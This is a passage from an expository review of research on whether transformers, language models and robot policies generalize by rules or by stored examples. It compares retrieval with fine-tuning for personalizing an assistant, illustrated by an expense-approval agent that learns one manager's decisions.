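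Chan and colleagues found that a language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based when it generalized from examples in its prompt. The prompts contained colour words, shape words and nonsense labels. Because the model might already prefer one feature, they compared its answers with those in a control condition where the examples favoured neither. In the control condition, it went by colour more often than by shape. It went by shape more often than in the control when the examples showed that shape determined the label, and by colour more often when they showed that colour did. A model with 7 billion parameters shifted less, and one with 1 billion hardly shifted, which is how an exemplar learner would behave.

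Size alone does not explain the difference, because adding layers and attention heads to the small transformers did not make them more rule-based in context. Training them on sequences whose answers required the rule did, and they then applied rules to new sequences too. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language has a similar effect because it is full of regularities that depend on few features, and that only larger models pick up these regularities. This explanation fits their results, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not compare language models trained with and without such regularities. They also did not test what the language models had learned in their weights.

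Later experiments confirm that training data can affect generalization in unexpected ways. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers trained on several simple types of function failed to learn combinations of them from examples in the input, but transformers trained on one particular combination could learn other combinations of the same functions. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) describes models that learned a rule from 30% of its possible examples. Adding 5% of the examples of a second rule stopped them from generalizing the first, although more data from another rule could help.

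Chan's transformers also generalized differently from Dasgupta's image networks. Both stored what they learned in their weights, but the transformers followed the rule, while the image networks were partly exemplar-based. The transformers' items had two cleanly separated features, whereas the image networks had to extract features such as "blond" or "male" from thousands of pixels. The architectures also differed, and neither study varied these factors one at a time. The pattern of rules from weights and exemplars from context is therefore a result about one kind of transformer on one kind of data.

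### Two mechanisms in one network

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside small transformers to find out how they use context. Each training sequence was a string of symbols drawn from a set of ten, and a table set the probability that one symbol would follow another. The researchers varied the number of different tables used in training.

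The network memorized the tables when it was trained on fewer than about 94. It averaged information over the whole sequence to identify which memorized table had produced the sequence, then predicted from its stored copy of that table. When the researchers replaced this internal average with one from another sequence, the network made predictions from the other sequence's table. This method failed on sequences from tables outside the training set. With more tables, the network learned to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the sequence and average what had followed them, which also works for new tables.

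The network that generalizes is the exemplar learner, because it looks up individual past cases in its context, while the memorizing network applies a stored summary and can't handle a new source. This lookup is close to a GCM with very high sensitivity, since only exact matches to the current symbol count. If agents that learn from people work in a comparable way, an agent trained on a few dozen managers might treat a new manager as the familiar one she most resembles, while an agent trained on thousands might consult the new manager's own record. The thresholds would differ, because they depend on the network and the task.

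Between about 94 tables and an estimated 7,000, the network learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorized tables if training continued. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the two mechanisms. Slowing the development of the general method roughly doubled the number of tables needed for the network to learn it first, and helping the network to memorize raised that number tenfold. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Among 64 networks with the same design and the same tables but different starting weights, some learned the general method early and others never did, so knowing all the training data would not have been enough to predict which method a network would learn.

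### Missing cases in arithmetic

Arithmetic has a rule that everyone knows and an unlimited supply of new cases, whereas categories of coloured shapes have only a few possible rules. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, trained language models on about 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they chose the test sums at random, the models got all of them right. They then withheld the block of 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and trained on the rest.

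Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on addition with a block of sums left out. A model that had learned addition would not have needed the missing sums, since it still had over 95% of the examples. GPT-2 got the missing sums near the edge of the block right but failed towards the middle. When the block was half as wide, so that every missing sum had close neighbours in training, the failures disappeared. Hu and colleagues found similar failures in four other mathematical tasks, and in the larger models Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They call this case-based reasoning, meaning that accuracy depends on nearby training cases, although the models did not look the cases up.

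After being trained to write out their working, the models could now add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48. The second sum requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was in the block left out of training. The models succeeded when each step had appeared in training and failed when one had not. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models were still not using rules. This seems too strong by their own definition, which counts a learner as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that training can easily cover. Column addition needs only 200 such facts, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, and the models may have learned the method without learning all of these facts.

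Hu and colleagues then put a short program for addition in the prompt and trained the models to quote and apply its rules at each step. After training on 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right. Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% after training on worked solutions without the rules. The remaining errors came from carrying out steps incorrectly, such as deleting two digits instead of one. These models were much better at following a rule than at extracting one from examples. Giving the expense assistant an explicit rule would therefore help only if the manager could write her rule down correctly.

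The models of that period also had difficulty stating rules. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) showed models five lists of numbers before and after a hidden transformation. With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time but transformed a new list correctly 68% of the time. Claude 3.5 scored 44% and 79%. Altering one example so that it broke the rule hurt both tasks about equally, so lucky guesses probably don't explain the difference. The models also did better when one of the examples was close to the new list. That is better evidence for exemplar-based generalization than the failure to state a rule, since people can also follow rules they can't put into words.

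### What later work has changed

A transformer can learn more than it could from similarity to its examples alone. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) demonstrates this with rows of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray hid the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. Changing any single cell reverses the outcome, so the patterns most similar to the hidden one all have the opposite outcome. Gray proved that nearest-neighbour methods, Gaussian processes and other methods that give closer examples more weight must therefore fail on the hidden pattern.

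Some two-layer transformers found the hidden outcome anyway, in 8 of 80 runs after brief training and in 47 of 60 runs after longer training on patterns that had failed at first. The transformers had to predict four steps ahead, so a wrong guess about the hidden pattern led to errors in later steps, where training could correct them. In a related task, transformers that predicted only one step ahead never recovered the missing outcomes.

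This may explain part of the contrast with the addition experiments. Nothing else in the training sums depended on the result of 4 + 4 + 1, so nothing could correct a wrong value. An agent that learns from people may sometimes have indirect evidence like that in Gray's experiments, but most missing decisions can't be inferred this way. For example, if the record lacks the manager's decision on one claim but includes the month's total, the agent can work out whether she approved it.

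Newer language models are much better at mathematics, but it is still hard to establish how they do it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 at three stages of its later training. Simple classifiers could read the carries in a sum from the model's internal activity. If the model used this information to compute the answer, changing a carry should change the digit that depends on it. In 64 sums, one method of changing the carries produced the expected answer 12.5% of the time in the final model and 1.6% at the earliest stage. A second method never produced it. The carries may be spread over parts of the network that the methods missed, or the model may not use them as the textbook procedure does.

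Dalton found a clearer change in the written working. The last stage of training rewarded the model for answers that could be checked, and the working it produced after that stage made the answers of all three versions more accurate. An observer can read and test written steps, which helps in predicting the answer, but Dalton did not establish that the steps fully describe how the model reaches it.

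### Fitting models of people to networks

The experiments so far judged networks by whether their answers were right, but psychologists can also fit prototype and exemplar models to a network's choices, as they do with people. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, had a language model generate roughly 10,000 category problems on everyday topics, such as telling healthy from unhealthy food by its salt, fat and protein content. They trained a transformer to solve such problems from examples in its context, then gave it the task Smith and Minda had used with people.

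At first the two models fitted the transformer's choices about equally well. With more examples, the exemplar model's advantage grew, as it had with people. A transformer trained on artificial problems generated from a statistical formula showed no such change, so the training problems again affected how the network generalized.

The earlier problem with decisiveness applies here too. To fit people's choices, Jagadish and colleagues adjusted how consistently the transformer chose its preferred answer, and the fitted value made its answers quite random. That randomness may explain some of the early tie between the models.

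A network's internal representations are also not enough to determine whether it generalizes from examples or from abstractions, because the same representations can support both. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the representations that the language model LLaMA3-70B formed from descriptions of objects. They sorted the objects into categories such as animals and food by comparing each object's representation with the average for each category. This method was right 90.6% of the time, and comparing representations with individual examples worked about as well.

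Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model would copy a misleading example. They put a description paired with the wrong word in the prompt, then asked for the word that matched the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong word. As they added correct pairs for other objects, it gradually switched to the right word, even though the misleading example still matched the question exactly. A learner that relied on similarity to examples would have kept copying. However, the model had learned the correct words from its training text, and it has no comparable knowledge of why a particular manager approved a trade-fair stand, so it might well keep copying a mistaken approval.

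### When a general statement should give way

A learner can also ignore details that matter. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested whether language models know when a general statement such as "airplanes are fast" applies. The statement should hold for red airplanes, more strongly for airplanes with powerful engines, and less for ones with broken engines. The study measured the probability that models assigned to the word "fast" after each description. It used 199 category-feature pairs and two model families with public training text, Pythia and OLMo 3.

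Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details. The smallest Pythia model kept the feature about as likely after an irrelevant detail in 71.4% of cases, and two of the larger ones did so in 95.5%. But larger models did worse when a detail should have strengthened the association. The smallest model raised the feature's probability in 81.9% of such cases, while a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters did so in 51.3% and the largest OLMo model in 49.7%, both about chance. Models of every size were also near chance at giving the feature a lower probability after a weakening detail than after an irrelevant one.

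Sentences like "Airplanes are fast" are common, and a model trained on many of them may give "fast" such a high probability that there is little room to raise it further. These figures therefore don't show that larger models have learned less about engines. Mun and colleagues think the figures result from memorization of the general statement. Their measure agreed well with another model's judgements of longer generated text, so it reflects more than the choice of a single word. But all the models tested were trained only to continue text, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

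Training text may explain some of the inflexibility, but it correlated only weakly with these models' performance. Mun and colleagues therefore trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on children's stories, to which they added statements about two invented categories. When the added text repeated the general statement word for word, the model kept the feature despite irrelevant details 90% of the time, but raised the feature's probability in a strengthening context only 3% of the time. When the text instead described how the feature depended on context, these figures were 35% and 62%, respectively. Training on unexplained exceptions largely removed the general association.

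A mixture of all the kinds of text did best overall by a small margin, satisfying 51% of the comparisons, against 47% for verbatim repetition. The experiment used one small model, two invented categories and a handful of test sentences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models. Still, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about training an agent on a summary of someone's preferences. If the training text repeats "the manager approves travel" hundreds of times, the agent may reliably apply that rule to every destination, but also to a trip that the manager would obviously question.

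### From coloured shapes to people's decisions

The results of these studies conflict partly because the tests reward different behaviour. Ignoring a feature is always right in the partial-exposure test, but in LECAT it is right only when the feature is irrelevant. A model that ignored everything except the category would look like an excellent rule learner in the first test and a rigid one in the second. The addition experiments instead test whether a model can succeed without nearby examples. A model that has learned most of a procedure can fail that test because of one missing step.

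The experimenters also choose the right answer in advance. In the partial-exposure test, Dasgupta and colleagues made colour determine the label. The manager, however, may have approved the documented warehouse claims for some other reason, such as their low cost, and then the simplest rule that fits the record would be wrong. An exemplar learner that is undecided about an undocumented sales claim may be more useful than a confident rule learner, provided it asks her when it is uncertain.

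A language model also has associations with words such as "sales" and "receipt" from its training. The 70-billion-parameter model preferred colour to shape even when the labels were nonsense, and its preferences among the features of real decisions are likely to be stronger and harder to guess. The Deep Value Benchmark brings the cue-conflict design closer to such decisions by pairing human values with superficial features. For an assistant that learns from a particular person, a tester can build a small version of either test by adding to that person's record a few decisions in which the suspected features don't occur together. This works only for features that the tester has thought of. A tester who doesn't suspect that the assistant is treating the sales team as a reason to approve won't think to add a warehouse claim with a receipt, which could show that the team is irrelevant.

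## The same information retrieved or trained into weights

A developer can store the manager's record and have the expense assistant look up a few past claims whenever a new one arrives, or train the model on the whole record and let it answer from its weights. Chan's small transformers followed a rule when they answered from weights and compared examples when they answered from context. But in experiments with ordinary language, models often do better with information in context, because they can draw conclusions from facts in their input that they fail to draw from the same facts in their weights.

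### Nearest-neighbour language models

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, gave a trained language model a memory for individual examples. For every word in a collection of text, their system stores a vector that represents the preceding words, along with the word itself. To continue a new text, it finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one and gives each a weight of exp(−d), where d is the squared distance. The neighbours' prediction is then

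p_neighbours(word) = (total weight of neighbours with that word) / (total weight of all neighbours)

This is essentially the GCM's choice rule, with each possible next word as a category. The system mixes the result with the language model's own prediction:

p(word) = λ · p_neighbours(word) + (1 − λ) · p_model(word)

On Wikipedia text, the best value of λ was 0.25. At that value, if the neighbours give a word a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.3, the mixture gives it 0.45.

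Khandelwal and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Looking up neighbours cut it from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the store held only text the model had already trained on. The weights had evidently not captured all the useful information in that text. In another comparison, a model trained on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) scored 19.59, and one trained on 3 billion scored 15.17. The first model scored 13.73 when it could look up neighbours in the 3 billion tokens, so retrieval from the larger collection worked better than training on it.

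The lookup helped most with names, facts and near-duplicate sentences, the kind of rare cases Feldman thinks a learner has to memorize. But it relied on the trained network to measure similarity. When the researchers instead mixed in a simple model based on short word sequences, perplexity improved by only about 0.2.

Better next-word prediction did not lead to better reasoning. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added neighbour lookup to three newer models with seven or eight billion parameters. One store held encyclopedia articles, reviews and news, and the other held mathematics textbooks. Each lowered perplexity on matching text, and scores rose slightly on simple tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Scores on reasoning tasks mostly stayed about the same or fell. With the encyclopedia store, Llama 2's score dropped from 14.8% to 12.1% on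 school mathematics problems and from 41.8% to 38.3% on difficult science questions. Geng and colleagues conclude that the lookup hurts reasoning, but most of the other changes were smaller than one percentage point, so the safer conclusion is that reasoning gained almost nothing.

The method cannot combine information from two neighbours, because each neighbour can only raise the probability of the word that followed it in the store. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. Wikipedia gives these facts in separate paragraphs, and the lookup found only actors from *Stargate SG-1*. Even when Geng and colleagues made sure the right answer was always among the neighbours, one model's score on such multi-step questions rose only from 25 to 50 out of 100.

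The stores are also very large. According to *MLP Memory* (2025), the store for a standard collection of 103 million words takes up nearly 500 gigabytes, even with a small language model. Researchers have therefore trained networks to imitate the lookup. The predictions these networks imitate are unusually narrow. *Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that neighbours typically give any probability to only two or three of about 50,000 tokens. In *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), the store is used only to produce training targets, and the finished network answers without it. Such a network has learned to answer much as a system that compares stored examples would, although it keeps no examples itself.

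### Facts in the input and facts in the weights

A system can also put retrieved text into the model's input, where the model can reason about it before answering. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested how much this matters. They gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its input or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required some inference.

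One set of facts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in training. In the test, the model saw the description and had to choose the name from four options. It got nearly all of these questions right with the whole training set in its input, but almost none after fine-tuning.

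The fine-tuned model's near-zero score was worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. The model always chose names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, and the right answer was never one of them, so the score reflects a strong learned bias as well as missing knowledge. The advantage of context was smaller but still clear on a hundred comparisons between invented things. For example, the model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

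Another test used 69 syllogisms. For example, from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning on such statements, the model drew some correct conclusions, perhaps because word association is enough for some forms of syllogism. It is not enough for most forms, and the model did much better when the statements were in its input.

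Fine-tuning and context gave closer results when the facts supported each other. Lampinen and colleagues took real knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. Fine-tuning now allowed some reversals. Having read that eagles have wings, for example, can help a model infer that eagles are birds. Context still did better overall, but it hardly helped when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

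To remedy this, the researchers had a language model do the reasoning before training. It rephrased and reversed each sentence and drew conclusions by linking each document to the rest, and the researchers added this text to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked far better than fine-tuning on the original data alone, and in many cases it beat having the original facts in context.

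The same remedy is riskier with a person's decisions. "Glon are less dangerous than femp" follows from the original statement, but one approved trade-fair stand doesn't establish that the manager accepts unfamiliar suppliers for events. Training the assistant on such conclusions would add guesses about the manager to its weights as if she had confirmed them. The experiments also give only indirect evidence about preferences, because they tested a single model, now old, on facts and a made-up procedure.

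### Complementary learning systems and latent learning

The argument for giving a model both kinds of memory comes from neuroscience. In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly set out what became known as *complementary learning systems theory*. It holds that the hippocampus quickly records individual episodes, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns general patterns from many of them. If the neocortex absorbed each new event at once, the changes would interfere with what it had already learned. The hippocampus can store the event separately and replay it over time, so the neocortex learns it gradually alongside everything else.

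In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) propose that memory for episodes also lets a learner use an old experience for a new purpose. The title refers to rat experiments by Blodgett (1929) and Tolman (1948). Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they returned hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place. Damage to the hippocampus removed this ability in some later experiments but not in others, so the hippocampus is probably only part of the explanation.

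Lampinen and colleagues sketch the idea formally. Let x be some information, t a task, and f(x, t) the correct answer. A network sees x and t together in training and learns to produce f(x, t). From other material, it also learns how to do a different task, t′. The claim is that the network will often fail to produce f(x, t′) when x is no longer in its input, even though it could do so if x were there. If x is "Plato taught Aristotle", they expect the following:

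| Question | Fact in the input | Fact only in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? (asked in training) | correct | correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? (not asked in training) | correct | usually wrong |

Retrieving the sentence about Plato puts the fact back into the input, where the network can reason from it.

They tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. In one experiment, the training data described 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 input symbols into symbols from a larger set. For some codebooks, the network saw the full list of translations, but certain entries never came up in the encoding exercises. It could later recite those entries and use them when the list was in its input, but it scored close to zero when it had to encode with them from memory. Retrieving a document with the list solved most of the problem, and had a similar effect on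 reversed facts.

The maze experiments are closer to the case of an agent learning from demonstrations. During training, 15 of the 20 objects in each maze served as destinations, and the agents only passed the other five. One group learned by trial and error, and another by imitating the best routes. Both groups found the other five objects more often when they could retrieve earlier episodes from the same maze, but they were still much worse at finding them than at finding the usual destinations.

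These gains depended on an *oracle*, meaning that the researchers chose what to retrieve, and they always included at least one relevant record, usually among a few irrelevant ones. A real system has to find that record itself, which may be difficult when the new task looks nothing like the old one. The networks also had to learn how to use retrieved text. When no training document required combining information within it, the networks got only about 12% of the reversals and 6% of the codebook tests right, even with the relevant records in their input.

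Retrieval of this kind need not produce exemplar-based generalization. The closest stored question to "Who taught Aristotle?" is "Who did Plato teach?", and its answer is "Aristotle". A learner that copied the answer from its closest example would get the question wrong. The network has to reason from the retrieved sentence to answer "Plato". A nearest-neighbour language model can only add weight to stored continuations, which may be why it gained so little on reasoning tasks.

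### Predicting one person's writing and choices

A person's record is messier than a list of invented facts. *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) compared the two methods on seven tasks with an 11-billion-parameter model. For retrieval, they put four of the user's past records into the prompt. For fine-tuning, they trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on that user's records alone. The table shows results for four of the tasks, using the best adapter size for each task and a retriever that chose the most suitable search method for each input.

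| Task | No personal data | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which paper a researcher would cite (accuracy) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 0.359 | 0.360 | 0.430 | 0.431 |
| Writing email subject lines (word overlap) | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Writing titles for scholarly articles (word overlap) | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.481 |

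Over all seven tasks, retrieval improved on the impersonal model by an average of 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two combined by 15.98%. The retrieval figure depends heavily on the search method. With plain keyword search, the average gain across the published scores is about 8%, still far more than adapters achieved.

The citation task looks like a case of latent learning. Its adapters trained on writing abstracts from titles, but the test was to choose which of two papers to cite, and they did barely better than chance. Latent learning can't be the whole explanation for the adapters' weak results, though, because the film adapters trained on exactly the task in the test and also gained almost nothing. Salemi and Zamani think the adapters had too little data. Users averaged about 16 to 205 records, depending on the task. As the number of records grew, adapters tended to help more and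 retrieval tended to help less, probably because the right record became harder to find.

For article titles, adapters did not help more when a researcher's record was longer, and Salemi and Zamani suspect that senior researchers had not written many of the papers in their records. In 17 of the 18 cases where performance dropped, the researcher was not the main author of most papers in the record. An expense record has the same problem if a deputy approves claims while the manager is on holiday. An assistant could then attribute the deputy's habits to the manager, whether it retrieves the record or is trained on it.

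Newer results do not all favour putting examples in the input. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for imitating people's product reviews, Reddit posts and article titles with models small enough for a phone. Putting examples in the input ranked first when the researchers measured the probability the models gave to what the person had actually written, but last when they measured how many words the models' own versions shared with the person's text.

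The best writing scores generally came from a *hypernetwork*, which reads a user's examples once and produces an adapter from them without further training. For reviews and Reddit posts, it improved the scores of more than three quarters of users in almost every set-up. It was trained partly to imitate a model that had the examples in its input, so here too the weights learned to reproduce an effect of context. Augenstein and colleagues expect both the hypernetwork and examples in the input to work badly for unusual users, because both methods learned how to adapt by training on other users' data. They think a model would need to be trained on an unusual user's own data, though they did not test this.

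A single score can also hide opposite effects on different questions. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) trained an adapter for each of 50 authors of online stories. On average, the adapters raised the probability of each token the author wrote by about 60%, while retrieval raised it by about 6%. Deng then tested both methods on 50 simulated users, asking about facts that were in their histories and facts that were not. Both methods were instructed to say when something had not come up. Retrieval correctly did so for 99.0% of the missing facts and the adapters for 53.3%, but retrieval recalled only 35.3% of the facts that were present, while the adapters recalled 70.7%. Some of retrieval's apparent reliability may therefore come from a tendency to answer that a fact is missing even when it is present.

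The advantage in style may not be general, since it disappeared when Deng used a different language model. On real product ratings, the adapters were right 31.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for always guessing the most common rating. A small pilot in *CRMA* (2026) found the reverse pattern on personal notes. Retrieval was better at style and looking up facts, and fine-tuning was better at drawing inferences. The pilot is weak evidence about the two methods because it fine-tuned a tiny model but gave the retrieved notes to a much stronger one.

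### Which new cases favour which method

Retrieval helps most clearly when an answer depends on one record and the question differs from those in training. Suppose the assistant was trained only to decide whether to approve claims, and the manager asks it to suggest a firm for a product launch. The trade-fair claim names a firm she has accepted, but nothing in training required the assistant to recall firms by what they supply. With the claim in its input, it could easily suggest that firm. Retrieval also suits a short record, or a decision the manager made yesterday.

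Training the information into weights is more promising than retrieving it when the relevant pattern is spread across many records. Each message the manager has sent may show only a little of how she words a refusal, so four retrieved messages may not show enough. The adapter needs many of her messages to learn from, and it works best when the new task resembles its training.

Either method could work better for the hall. If the trade-fair stand is the right precedent, retrieval can supply it only if the search finds it. A search by wording might return earlier room bookings instead, and the assistant could reason well from those and still miss the decision that mattered. An assistant trained on the whole record would not depend on a search, but its weights might not have kept the stand in a form it could use for the hall.

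### Models built from interviews and survey answers

Some researchers try to predict a person's answers to new questions from an interview or a long survey, and often call the result a digital twin. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes several of these projects. One dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people, who repeated some of the tasks later. The repeats provide a benchmark, because a model can hardly be expected to predict people's answers more accurately than their own earlier answers do.

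Fine-tuning on survey data can damage a model's other abilities. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500 to compare it with models that had a person's full profile in the prompt. The trained model became worse at following instructions and began to answer in different formats, which required changes to its prompts. An accuracy comparison can then partly measure whether a model still answers in the required form.

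*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tests whether individual answers add anything to a summary of them, using three recent models. Some versions get only a person's background, others also get a written summary of past answers, and others get the summary plus the past answers most relevant to the new question. Any difference between the last two comes from the retrieved answers, so this tests cases against summaries more directly than comparing an adapter with retrieval does.

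An assistant may have good average accuracy without having learned much about the individual. If nearly all managers approve taxi fares, it can predict this manager's decisions on them without learning anything about her. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of people's personality scores and found that many models stayed close to the population average or to their own general expectations. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but even it did better only in some cases.

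One way to detect this is to swap the records, as Augenstein and colleagues did to check that their hypernetwork was using each person's examples. A tester could give the expense assistant another manager's claims and ask it to predict this manager's decisions. If it predicts just as well with the wrong record, its accuracy comes from what managers have in common. The test is most useful on claims the two managers would disagree about, such as the hall.

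## Agents that act from stored demonstrations or learned summaries

An agent that acts in the world changes what it sees next, whereas an expense assistant that wrongly queries one claim still receives the same next claim. If a robot arm reaches two centimetres too far to the left, it gets a camera image that no demonstrator recorded, and another mistake there takes it even further from the demonstrations. Small errors can add up in this way, so it matters whether an agent's way of generalizing leads it back towards familiar situations.

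### Opening a cabinet by looking up similar scenes

The usual way to teach a robot from human demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*. A network trains on pairs of camera images and human movements until it can predict the movement from the image. The finished *policy*, the part of an agent that chooses actions, then works from its weights alone. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, compared policies of this kind with one that looks movements up. Three people opened kitchen cabinets with a hand-held grabber that had a camera on it, which provided 71 demonstrations for training. The lookup policy chooses each movement in four steps:

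1. A vision network turns the current camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes.
2. The policy measures the distance from this embedding to that of every recorded frame and picks the nearest few.
3. It averages the movements that people made in those frames, giving each a weight of exp(−distance).
4. The robot makes the resulting movement, takes a new image and starts again.

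Suppose the three nearest frames are at distances 1, 2 and 3, and in them people moved the grabber 4, 2 and 0 centimetres to the left. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the robot moves about 3.2 centimetres to the left. Such an average cannot exceed the largest stored value, which is why the estimate for a dinner for ten could not exceed 180 dollars. The limit matters less here, because the next movement towards a handle usually resembles one that somebody has made. The method also assumes that the average of several good movements is good. If one person reaches around an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average movement goes straight into the obstacle.

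The table shows how often the robot opened the door. The trained policy used the same vision network as the lookup policy, so the two differed only in how they chose movements.

| Cabinet | Trials per policy | Trained policy | Lookup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three familiar cabinets | 30 | 53.3% | 80% |
| One cabinet, unchanged | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| Signs and handle covered | 10 | 10% | 70% |
| Signs, handle and one bin covered | 10 | 0% | 50% |
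| Signs, handle and both bins covered | 10 | 0% | 0% |

Across the three changed scenes, the lookup policy succeeded 40% of the time and the trained one 3.3%. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, even with only ten trials per scene for each policy. Pari and colleagues think the lookup policy recovers better from its own errors because the recorded movements tend to bring the gripper back to the centre.

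The lookup policy still depended on how its vision network was trained. When the researchers replaced that network with one trained only on general photographs, the robot grasped the handle in 20% of trials and never opened the door. The vision network determines which scenes count as similar, as the attention weights do in the GCM.

### A trained policy that replays its examples

A trained network can also behave like a lookup table. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion policies, a widely used method that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements, guided by camera images. The researchers trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place, and left a square in the middle of the workspace with no demonstrations.

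To find out whether the policy blended demonstrations or copied them, they used the score

similarity = 1 − (distance from the robot's path to the nearest demonstrated path) / (distance between that path and the second-nearest)

A path halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5 and an exact copy scores 1. When the cup stood between practised positions, the policy closely copied one of the four nearest demonstrations rather than taking an intermediate path. It also copied when the researchers replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. In such unfamiliar scenes it usually copied the same one or two demonstrations, whether or not they suited the cup's position.

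He and colleagues propose that the policy finds the closest training image and recalls the movements that went with it. The robot's paths are strong evidence of copying but, as with GPT-J, they do not show that the network compares images. The small number of demonstrations probably also contributes to the copying. In a simpler task, the researchers trained a large network of the same general type to generate points on the outline of a star. With 20 examples it reproduced those points, and with 100,000 it filled in the whole outline.

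They then built an actual lookup table. It stores an embedding of every recorded frame, finds the closest match to the current scene and replays the movements that followed. In familiar scenes, both policies completed every grasp, and the table chose its movements in about 0.009 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the other policy. A cruder table that compared images pixel by pixel always found the right demonstration in familiar scenes but completed only 63.3% of the grasps.

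The table can also flag a scene as unfamiliar when even its closest match is too far away. With a strict threshold, one version flagged all seven changed scenes in the test. With a looser one, it flagged two and found the right demonstration for the other five. The trained policy matched the right demonstration in five of the seven scenes and gave no warning in the other two. These tests scored the match with a demonstration, so they do not show how often the robot would have grasped the cup.

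The expense assistant could use the warning to ask the manager whenever no past claim was close enough. Someone would have to choose the threshold, and a strict one would send her many claims that the assistant could have handled.

### How the comparison changes with more demonstrations

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval with training on many tasks at once. Its retrieval method, MT3, first selects the demonstrations of the requested skill, such as opening a bottle, then picks the one in which the object's shape and position best match those of the object in front of the robot. It calculates where the gripper should start, moves it there and replays the recorded motion without averaging it with others.

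Over 3,450 trials, MT3 with three demonstrations per task outperformed every trained alternative, even when the alternatives had 50 per task. Some of this advantage came from MT3's built-in geometry, which adjusts a movement to an object's position. The trained policies had to learn that adjustment from the same few examples. But replaying a demonstration also worked better on average when the methods differed only in how they handled the object once the gripper was in place.

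The trained policy that learned whole motions improved quickly between 10 and 50 demonstrations per task, while the methods that split each motion into two stages levelled off. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the policy to overtake these methods with enough data. It also benefited from variety, doing about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 over 12. Unlike this policy, MT3 cannot combine demonstrations, so when the right motion lies between two recorded ones, it picks one of them.

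More variety even made MT3 worse at tasks it had already seen. As the number of similar objects grew, it sometimes chose a demonstration with the wrong object because that object's position was a better match. Similarly, as its record grows, an expense assistant could choose a past claim that matches the new one in price and date over one that matches in purpose.

The researchers then gave MT3 one demonstration for each of 1,000 everyday tasks, which took 17 hours to record. It succeeded in 78.25% of trials on those tasks and in 68% on 100 further tasks with new objects. Many failures involved a small but important feature. For example, the system sometimes got a kettle's orientation wrong by 180 degrees because the spout is a small part of the kettle's overall shape. The invoice that asks for payment into a private account is difficult for the same reason.

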